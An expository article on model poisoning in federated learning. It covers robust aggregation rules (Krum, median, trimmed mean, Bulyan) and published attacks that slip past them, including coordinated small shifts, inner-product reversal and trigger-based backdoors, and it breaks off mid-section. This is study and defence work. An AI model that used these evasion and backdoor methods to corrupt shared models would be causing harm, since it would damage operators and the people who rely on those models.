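# Model poisoning by malicious clients in federated learning

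## How federated learning works and what a malicious client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organizations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the clients' changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on them are useful for training but often too private to collect.

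Because the server cannot see the clients' data, it cannot check whether a client trained honestly, on real examples, or at all. An attacker who controls a client can send any vector of the right length as its update, and the server will combine it into the shared model. Researchers call this attack model poisoning.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, typically between 500 and 10,000 of them for a model on phones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a round into five steps:

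1. The server selects clients from those that are eligible. A phone may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. The server sends the selected clients the current shared model, known as the global model, and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server aggregates the updates into one. It may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
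5. The server applies the aggregate to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

Let $n$ be the number of clients in a round, of which $f$ are malicious. The global model at the start of round $t$ is a vector of parameters $w_t$. Client $i$ holds $m_i$ training examples, and the clients in the round hold $m$ in total. $F_i(w)$ is the average loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) of model $w$ on client $i$'s examples.

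In the simplest algorithm, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient, $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, which points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The server then takes a step of size $\eta$ the opposite way, weighting each client by its amount of data:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, g_i$$

This spends a whole exchange of messages on a single training step, and on phones communication is the main cost. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, therefore has each client take many steps before it reports. The client starts from $w_t$, goes through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$ examples, which makes about $E m_i / B$ steps, and ends with a model of its own, $w_{t+1}^i$. Its update is the difference $\Delta_i = w_{t+1}^i - w_t$, and the server computes

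$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{m_i}{m}\, \Delta_i$$

The result equals the weighted average of the clients' models. If every client takes one step on all its data, then $\Delta_i = -\eta g_i$ and FedAvg becomes FedSGD, so $\Delta_i$ can stand for the update in both. Some variants multiply the aggregate by a server learning rate, which is 1 in the formula above.

McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. Averaging neural networks can produce a bad model, as it did when they trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points. When both models began from the same point, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 of the round provides this common starting point. Google, Apple and Meta have built production systems for federated learning, and in *Federated Learning in Practice*,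 Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

Research on attacks often gives all clients equal weight, so the aggregate is the plain average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i$. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in its benchmark of poisoning attacks and defenses. Equal weights also close a small loophole, in which a client overstates its count $m_i$ to gain weight. A server that never sees the data has to take that count largely on trust.

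### Phones and organizations

Federated learning has two main settings, which put an attacker in very different positions. Cross-device training draws on phones or other devices, up to about ten billion of them according to the survey by Avent and colleagues. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and 5% or more of those are expected to drop out. Cross-silo training involves 2 to 100 organizations, such as hospitals or banks, most of which take part in every round.

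Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented cross-device deployment. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes more than twenty language models of a few million parameters each. Google trained them on populations it estimates at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices, usually aiming for at least 6,500 phones per round. To protect privacy, the system limits the length of each update and adds random noise to the aggregate. In the published algorithm, the phone itself scales down an update that is too long, so a phone running altered code can ignore the limit.

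Later figures show how rarely a single phone takes part in training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of 35.5 million available phones, 8.5 million contributed, which works out at about 2.3 rounds per contributing phone.

The same paper describes the system that Google has since put into production for Gboard. Phones now upload encrypted training data, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that keep the data hidden even from the operator. Daly and colleagues built the system for privacy and efficiency, but it also stops attackers from forging updates on a phone, because the phone no longer computes them. An attacker can still upload false data, and can still forge updates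 in systems where clients do their own training.

Zhang and colleagues give WeBank, a Chinese online bank that has used federated learning to rate the credit of small enterprises, as an example of the cross-silo setting. In a group of ten equally weighted organizations, one malicious member contributes a tenth of the aggregate in every round. It can also watch how the global model responds and adjust its next update, which a phone that participates in only two or three rounds has little chance to do.

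### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt a client's contribution at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, and the client's unmodified software computes an update from them. A common method is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels every example of class $l$ as class $L - 1 - l$, given $L$ classes numbered from 0. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly.

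Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, because the attacker can directly send any update that poisoned data would produce. A defense that withstands arbitrary updates therefore also withstands poisoned data. A defense that withstands poisoned data may still fail against arbitrary updates, because no data could produce many of them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy example, the function $\max(x, y)$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is 1 where $x$ is larger and 0 where $x$ is smaller. No inputs make the derivative 50, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger in general, but knew of no formal statement of this.

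Model poisoning gives an attacker more power than data poisoning but requires more access. An attacker can poison data just by influencing what the client trains on, which for a keyboard app could mean typing. To poison the model, the attacker must control the client's software. On phones, that means getting past the operating system's protections on each device, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect a model-poisoning attacker to control far fewer phones than a data-poisoning one. A malicious organization doesn't face this obstacle if it is itself a client, because it already runs its own software.

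### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all or most inputs. At the extreme, the model never learns anything useful, but a milder attack may serve the attacker better. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting-recognition model that reaches 85% accuracy without an attack and 78 to 82% with one. An operator who has never seen the model reach 85% may think the lower accuracy is the best it can do, and a competitor could profit from the difference.

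A backdoor attack makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses while it works normally on the rest. The attacker may train the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small mark that makes it label any picture of a green car as a "bird". With a semantic backdoor, the model mislabels every green car without any added mark. Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker intended. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will miss the attack.

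Terminology varies between papers. Many, including the survey by Avent and colleagues, use "targeted attack" for backdoors in general, while Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve it for attacks on particular inputs or classes. Backdoor and untargeted attacks can also overlap, since a backdoor tied to a feature that occurs in every input amounts to an untargeted attack.

### What the attacker knows

The server sends the global model to every client it selects, so an attacker who has broken into one can read the model's parameters. Published attacks differ widely in how much else they assume the attacker knows.

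The least demanding attacks need only the data on the attacker's own clients. The attacker can compute the honest update $\Delta_i$ and send $-\lambda \Delta_i$ instead, for some positive $\lambda$, which pushes the model away from what it would learn from the client's data. A cruder method is to send random noise. Zhang and colleagues note that both methods are disruptive and need few resources, but that defenses based on robust statistics filter them out well.

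Other attacks require knowledge of the honest clients' updates. An attacker who knows how widely these updates normally vary can keep a forged one within that range so that it looks ordinary. A deployed system does not give the attacker this information, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider access to all clients' data impractical. The attacker therefore usually estimates the honest updates by computing updates from the clean data on the clients it controls and treating them as a sample of the rest. This sample is less representative when the clients' data differ more.

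The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine updates. It can then search for the most harmful update that the rule will still let through. An attack designed around a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. An attacker that doesn't know the rule can guess one and optimize against it. Whatever it knows, an attacker that controls several clients can pool their data and coordinate their updates.

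### Byzantine clients

Theoretical work usually assumes a very powerful attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the malicious participants know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that all the others send, and cooperate with one another. It calls such participants Byzantine, a term from an older problem in distributed computing.

In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published an allegory about Byzantine generals who surround a fortress and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, though some of them are traitors. If four of nine generals favor attack and four favor retreat, a traitorous ninth can send a vote for attack to the first group and a vote for retreat to the second, so that the first group attacks alone.

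A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way at all, rather than merely stopping. The term covers accidents as well as malice. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biased samples of data as possible causes. In federated learning with a central server, a client may send anything, like a traitor in the Byzantine generals allegory. But unlike the generals, the clients do not have to reach agreement among themselves, since they all report to one server, which the theory assumes is reliable.

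### One client against the average

Against a plain average, a single Byzantine client is enough. Let client $n$ be the malicious one, and let $U$ be any vector that the attacker wants the average to equal. The client sends the first line below, and the server then computes the second:

$$\Delta_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \Delta_i$$

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \Delta_i + \Delta_n\right) = \frac{1}{n}\, nU = U$$

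Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$ with non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, so weighting clients by how much data they have does not help. Setting the malicious client's weight to zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client is malicious.

The attacker does not need exact knowledge of the other updates either. If their true sum is $S$ and the attacker uses an estimate $\hat{S}$ in the first line, the average is $U + (S - \hat{S})/n$, so the estimation error is divided by $n$. Even if the attacker ignores the other clients and sets $\hat{S} = 0$, the average differs from $U` by only $S/n$, roughly the progress of one ordinary round. That difference is too small to matter to an attacker who wants to wreck the model with a very large $U$.

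The malicious update's size makes the attack detectable. Suppose 99 of 100 clients are honest and each sends 0.01 for some parameter, while the attacker wants an average of −1. The malicious client has to send −100.99, about ten thousand times the honest value in magnitude. If $f$ clients collude, each can send $1/f$ of the required total, but these smaller updates are still conspicuous when $f$ is a small part of $n$, the total number of clients. A server that can see the individual updates can scale down any that exceed a set length, a defense called norm bounding. It can also replace the average with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, which a minority of extreme updates cannot shift arbitrarily far.

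## Krum, median and trimmed mean as replacements for averaging

To compare the robust aggregation rules with plain averaging, suppose a model has a single parameter and seven clients send updates for it. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The other two are malicious and each send −10. The average of all seven is about −2.11, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, about twice as far as the honest average would have moved it.

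### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for a parameter and keeps the middle one. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but the server removes the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2f$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes how well models train under both rules.

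In the example, the sorted values are −10, −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops both −10s and also 1.1 and 1.2, because malicious values could be at either end. The remaining 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 average about 0.97, slightly less than the honest clients' average of 1.04.

As long as fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median lies within the range of the honest values, and so does every value that remains after trimming. A malicious client can still send a value inside that range, but it cannot push the result outside. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the operator to choose $f$ in advance. If $f$ is too low, malicious values stay in the average, and if it is too high, the server discards honest values unnecessarily.

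### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and picks one of them. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two malicious clients can defeat it. One sends an update so distant that it pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that average. The server then picks the second client's update, because the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

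Krum prevents this by leaving distant updates out of the comparison:

1. For each client $i$, the server computes the squared distance from $\Delta_i$ to every other update.
2. It adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these. The sum is the client's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score as the aggregate and discards the rest.

With seven clients and $f = 2$, each score covers the three nearest neighbors:

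| Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| −10 (two clients) | 0, 118.81, 121 | 239.81 |

Krum's score counts only $n - f - 2$ neighbors, although an honest client has $n - f - 1$ honest peers. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) explains that leaving one out ensures that some honest update lies at least as far away as any neighbor in the score. The proof of Krum's resilience uses this to limit how distant a malicious neighbor can be.

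Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, so it needs at least seven clients when $f = 2$. Every score then includes at least one honest neighbor. If three of the seven clients were malicious, each score would cover only two neighbors. Three identical malicious updates of −10 would all score zero, and Krum would pick one of them even though most of the clients were honest. The median would still lie within the range of the honest updates.

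Multi-Krum averages several updates instead of keeping one. Blanchard and colleagues described two versions. In the first, the server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside and repeats the process until it has $k$ updates. In the second, it computes the scores once and takes the $k$ updates with the lowest scores, which needs about a $k$th of the computation. *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, from the federated learning framework Flower, uses the second version. In the example, this version gives about 1.03 for $k = 3$. For $k = 5$, it selects all the honest clients and gives their exact average, 1.04.

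### The geometric median

The plain average minimizes the total squared distance to the updates. The geometric median minimizes the total distance, without the squaring:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|z - \Delta_i\|$$

Squaring the distances gives a distant update a strong pull on the result, while without squaring every update pulls equally hard, however far away it is. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is 1.0 in the example. With more parameters, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

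*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced RFA, a federated learning method that combines client updates using the geometric median. The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it by computing a few weighted averages in succession, each time giving less weight to updates far from the current estimate. This takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging.

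Suppose malicious clients hold a share $\theta < 1/2$ of the total weight. For any reference point, such as the best possible model, the distance to the geometric median is at most $2(1-\theta)/(1-2\theta)$ times the distance to the farthest honest client. This factor is 2.25 when $\theta = 0.1$ and 6 when $\theta = 0.4$, and it grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches $1/2$.

RFA uses only averages, so it can run on top of cryptography that hides individual updates from the server. But Pillutla and colleagues assume that malicious clients follow the aggregation protocol even if they send corrupted updates, so the method doesn't cover fully Byzantine clients.

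### How accurate the median and trimmed mean are

An aggregate within the range of honest values may still lead to a poor model. Yin and colleagues therefore studied the error of the final model, which they measured as the distance between its parameters and the best possible ones. Let each of the $n$ clients hold $s$ examples, all drawn from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than

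$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

The first term is the unavoidable error caused by the malicious clients, and recruiting more clients doesn't lower it if the malicious share stays the same. The second term is the ordinary statistical error from having only $ns$ examples.

The trimmed mean reaches this order of error, up to logarithmic factors. The median has an additional term of order $1/s$, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This term hardly matters if each client holds many examples. For 100 clients with 10,000 examples each, ten of them malicious, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001 before constants. But for 6,500 phones with 100 examples each, the median's extra term is 0.01, about eight times the ordinary statistical error.

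These guarantees require strong assumptions. The trimmed mean needs gradients whose extreme values are rare, and the median needs gradients that are not too skewed. The theorem for the median also requires the number of clients to exceed four times the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Training a keyboard model with a few million parameters on 6,500 phones per round falls far short of that requirement. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, both proofs show only that the gradient becomes small at some point during training.

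The rules can work well even where the theorems don't apply. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues divided a set of handwritten digits among 40 clients, two of which trained on flipped labels. Under plain averaging, the attack reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was mild, since the malicious clients computed ordinary gradients on false labels and didn't try to evade the rules.

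### Krum's resilience condition

For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee, about the direction of each step. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $F$ the aggregation rule's output. They call a rule $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if, whatever $f$ malicious clients send,

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees. In words, the output must point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. A second condition keeps its size from fluctuating too much.

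The proof assumes that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is $g$. If $\sigma$ is the typical error in one parameter and the model has $d$ parameters, an honest gradient is typically off by a vector of length $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Krum is resilient if $n \ge 2f + 3$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

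For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 20.8, so the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the typical error in an honest client's gradient. Larger batches reduce this error, but it shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. A client whose error is as long as the true gradient would need about 430 times as many examples per batch to meet this condition.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as training approaches a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat. Inside that region, malicious clients can use the noise in the honest gradients to bias which update Krum selects.

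Like the analysis by Yin and colleagues, this one covers clients that send a single gradient per round. Neither covers federated averaging, in which clients take many training steps before reporting. Both analyses, like the convergence proof for RFA, also assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. This is rarely true of phones or hospitals, and when honest updates differ widely, the rules may discard some of them as outliers.

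### Large models and Bulyan

A distance combines the differences in all parameters into one number, which makes it a weak test for a large model. If two honest updates typically differ by $\delta$ in each of $d$ parameters, the distance between them is $\delta\sqrt{d}$. A malicious update that matches the honest average in every parameter but one can therefore be off by about $\delta\sqrt{d}$ in that one and still look as close as an honest update. With a million parameters, that is a thousand times the normal difference.

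In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) described an attack on Krum and similar rules. The attacker takes the average of the honest gradients and adds to one coordinate the largest amount that the rule will still accept. The attack is consistent with the proof that training converges, because a neural network's loss has many nearly flat regions, and it can steer training into one where the model is useless. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any single parameter doesn't help, because the attacker can then shift every parameter by nearly the maximum the rule accepts.

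Their remedy, Bulyan, combines Krum with a form of trimming. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen update each time, until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to it. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so that honest updates form a clear majority of those selected and the median of each parameter stays within the honest range. With two malicious clients, it needs at least eleven clients in total, so the seven in the example are too few. With eleven, the server selects seven updates and averages three values for each parameter.

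El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan reduces how far an attacker can shift each parameter from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $1/\sqrt{d}$. However, Bulyan tolerates less than a quarter of the clients being malicious, compared with almost half for Krum. It also still allows attacks that make small changes to many parameters at once.

The median and trimmed mean, which work on one parameter at a time, can also become less accurate as models grow. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares them with more elaborate estimators under a weaker assumption than Yin and colleagues made, that the variance of the honest gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If a share $\epsilon$ of the clients is malicious and the model has $d$ parameters, the error of the median or trimmed mean can be of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$,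 while the best estimators achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For a model with a million parameters, the extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is a thousand.

Krum has a further problem with neural networks whose layers differ greatly in size. The largest layers dominate the distance between updates, regardless of how much each layer matters to the model. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, give the example of an image classifier in which one layer has about ten times as many parameters as another. They apply the aggregation rule to each layer separately and combine the results. They also clip long updates to the median length, then compare the updates' directions instead of the distances between them. In their image-classification experiments with Krum, Bulyan and a relative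 of the geometric median, these changes raised accuracy by up to 16%.

### Tighter bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum has long been more popular in practice than Krum, but less had been proved about it. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the version that computes scores only once is resilient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in 2019 that it is, for $k \le n - f - 2$ and honest gradients from a single distribution. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved a stronger result, which makes no assumption about how the honest updates are distributed and allows $k$ up to $n - f$. They present it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is true only in this stronger sense.

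Their measure compares the error of a rule with the disagreement among the honest clients. For a set $S$ of $n - f$ updates with mean $\bar{\Delta}_S$, the robustness coefficient of a rule $F$ is

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n,\; S} \; \frac{\|F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar{\Delta}_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_S\|^2}$$

$S$ is the set of honest clients, and the supremum is the worst case over all possible updates and choices of $S$. In the seven-client example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.0104 and Krum's output is 0.04 from their mean, which gives a ratio of 0.15. For the plain average, the ratio is about 957, and the attacker can make it arbitrarily large.

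Krum's ratio can be much higher than 0.15. Suppose three honest clients send 1, while two honest clients and both malicious clients send 0. The honest mean is 0.6, but Krum picks 0, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The server cannot single out the malicious updates because they are identical to honest ones.

The measure refines one from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which allowed any sufficiently large $\kappa$ to describe a rule, so two rules' values were not directly comparable. The new coefficient is the smallest $\kappa$ that describes a rule. The loss in the final model's quality grows at most in proportion to this coefficient. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$.

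For Multi-Krum with $k$ selected updates, Bareilles and colleagues proved that

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\ \left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{k}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{k}} + \frac{f}{k}\right)^2\right\}$$

If each score is a mean rather than a sum, the honest updates' scores average at most twice the variance of those updates, so the $k$ lowest scores average no more than that. An update with a low score must be close to the honest mean, because at least $n - 2f$ of its $n - f$ nearest updates are honest.

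This definition counts one more neighbor than the original Krum, and the result holds for any $n > 2f$. With the extra neighbor, Krum would have chosen an honest update in the case of three malicious clients out of seven, because the score of each −10 would have included its distance to an honest update.

For Krum itself, where $k = 1$, the first term in the braces applies. It lowers the constant in the upper bound from 6 to about 5.83. The lower bound rises much more. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the bounds are as follows:

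| Rule | Lower bound on $\kappa^*$ | Upper bound on $\kappa^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* | 0.125 | 6.75 |
| Krum, Bareilles and colleagues | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum with $k = 90$, Bareilles and colleagues | 0.50 | 2.62 |

In this case Multi-Krum's upper bound starts to fall once $k$ reaches 39 and is lowest at $k = n - f = 90$. That fits the experience that averaging more updates works better. But the ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so the bounds don't prove that Multi-Krum has the smaller coefficient. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. With no attackers and $k = n$, Multi-Krum is the plain average, so its coefficient is 0, but the bound is 1. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

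### Computing cost and accuracy without an attack

Robust aggregation rules take more computation than plain averaging in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. With $n$ clients and $d$ model parameters, plain averaging takes time proportional to $nd$. The median and trimmed mean add a factor of about $\log n$ for sorting. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of updates, which takes time proportional to $n^2 d$. Ten organizations make only 45 pairs, but 6,500 phones make about 21 million, and each comparison covers all $d$ parameters.

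Shejwalkar and colleagues measured what the rules cost in accuracy, using 1,000 clients with differing shares of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The results date from 2021:

| Rule | Clients needed for $f$ malicious | Server computation | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | tolerates none | $nd$ | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | $2f + 1$ | $nd \log n$ | 86.6% |
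| Multi-Krum | $2f + 3$ | $n^2 d$ | 86.2% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | $2f + 1$ | $nd$ per weighted average | 84.6% |
| Median | $2f + 1$ | $nd \log n$ | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | $4f + 3$ | $n^2 d$ | 81.1% |
| Krum | $2f + 3$ | $n^2 d$ | 46.9% |

Krum lost almost 40 percentage points because each round uses one client's update and discards the rest. That update reflects only one client's data, and its random errors do not cancel as they would in an average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that without attackers, Krum may need up to $n$ times as many steps as averaging. Multi-Krum with $k = n - f - 2$ needs only $n/k$ times as many, or about 14% more for 100 clients and $f = 10$.

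## Small coordinated changes that pass robust rules

Robust aggregation rules protect the global model from updates that lie far from the rest. An attacker can get past them by shifting all the malicious updates in the same direction while keeping each one close to the honest updates. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that this can ruin a model even when all clients hold data from the same distribution, as the proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume.

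### A Little Is Enough

Honest clients train on different examples, so their values for a parameter $j$ scatter around a mean $\mu_j$ with a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The attack hides inside this scatter. All malicious clients send the same update, whose value for each parameter is

$$\mu_j - z\sigma_j$$

with a single $z$ for the whole model. (Baruch and colleagues add the shift instead of subtracting it, which makes no difference to the argument.) The attacker can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from its own clients' honest updates, without seeing anyone else's.

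To choose $z$, the attacker asks how far out its clients can go and still control the median. That takes a majority of $\lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor$ clients. The attacker has $f$, so it needs $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$ honest clients whose values happen to lie even farther out than its own. The other $n - f - s$ honest clients may lie on the inner side. If honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function $\Phi$, the largest workable shift is

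$$z_{\max} = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f} \right\}$$

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients with values lower than its own. That leaves 24 of the 26 honest clients above it, and $24/26 \approx 0.923$ gives a $z$ of about 1.43. The two outlying honest clients and the 24 malicious ones then fill the lowest 26 places, and the median equals the malicious value. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) notes that the outlying honest clients are also more likely than the attackers to look Byzantine to a defense.

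*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) gives the formula in this form and credits it to Baruch and colleagues. The first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper divided by all 50 clients, as if the malicious ones were scattered too, and got 48/50 and a $z$ of 1.75.

The permitted shift shrinks quickly when the attacker controls fewer clients. With ten malicious clients out of 50, the fraction is 24/40 and $z$ is about 0.25.

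Krum lets an attacker make larger changes than the median does. Let $V$ be the sum of $\sigma_j^2$ over all parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is about $2V$, because both scatter around the mean. The squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is about $(1 + z^2)V$, because only the honest one scatters. For any $z$ below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to pick it, which can happen even when only one client sends it.

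Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious and $z = 1$. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative losses, since the small network reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack, so the resulting accuracies were roughly 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%. With 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

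Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the clients shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. But a server can't rely on plain averaging, because a single client could wreck the average by sending a huge update.

The experiment used a shift of $z = 1$, which exceeds the formula's limit of $z_{\max} \approx 0.28$ for ten malicious clients out of 51. At this shift, the malicious values no longer set the median. But the experiment's variant of the trimmed mean keeps the $n - 2f$ values nearest the median, and these can still include identical malicious values one standard deviation from the mean.

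The damage from a given shift depends on the task. When Baruch and colleagues moved every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, with no defense in place, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%. Clients' updates soon become similar when training on digits, so an attacker can make only smaller changes without standing out.

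An attacker can also insert a backdoor while staying within the same range. The attacker trains a model on images that carry a trigger, penalizes its distance from the honest mean, and clips every parameter to within $z\sigma_j$ of that mean. With 12 of 51 clients malicious and a $z$ of only 0.2, adding a bright five-by-five-pixel square to the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture produced the attacker's label 81% of the time under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to between 52% and 56% under the three robust rules, but an operator who had never seen a model trained without the attack might not find that suspicious.

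A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, asked whether its message was the tautology that defenses fail when the assumptions in their proofs don't hold. That fairly describes the theory. Krum's guarantee, for instance, holds only if the true gradient is many times longer than the typical error in one client's gradient. But the experiments used standard datasets and ordinary training, so they show that the assumptions fail under conditions an operator would meet in practice.

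### Close to the mean but pointing the wrong way

Suppose honest clients' updates to a parameter average 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lowering that average by 0.3 standard deviations changes it to −0.05, which is still close to the honest mean but moves the parameter in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses this reversal in an attack called inner product manipulation.

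For small steps, training lowers the loss only if the aggregate points within 90 degrees of the true gradient $g$, so that their inner product is positive. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement for any aggregation rule $F$:

$$\langle g, \mathbb{E}F \rangle \ge 0$$

A bound on the distance between $F$ and $g$ does not ensure this. As training approaches a minimum, $g$ shrinks while the noise in the clients' gradients remains, and eventually an error within the bound is large enough to reverse the step. Krum's guarantee concerns direction, but it stops holding at the same stage. Xie and colleagues stress that the earlier theorems are correct but their guarantees are too weak.

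In the attack, every malicious client sends the honest mean, reversed and scaled by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$-\frac{\epsilon}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \Delta_i$$

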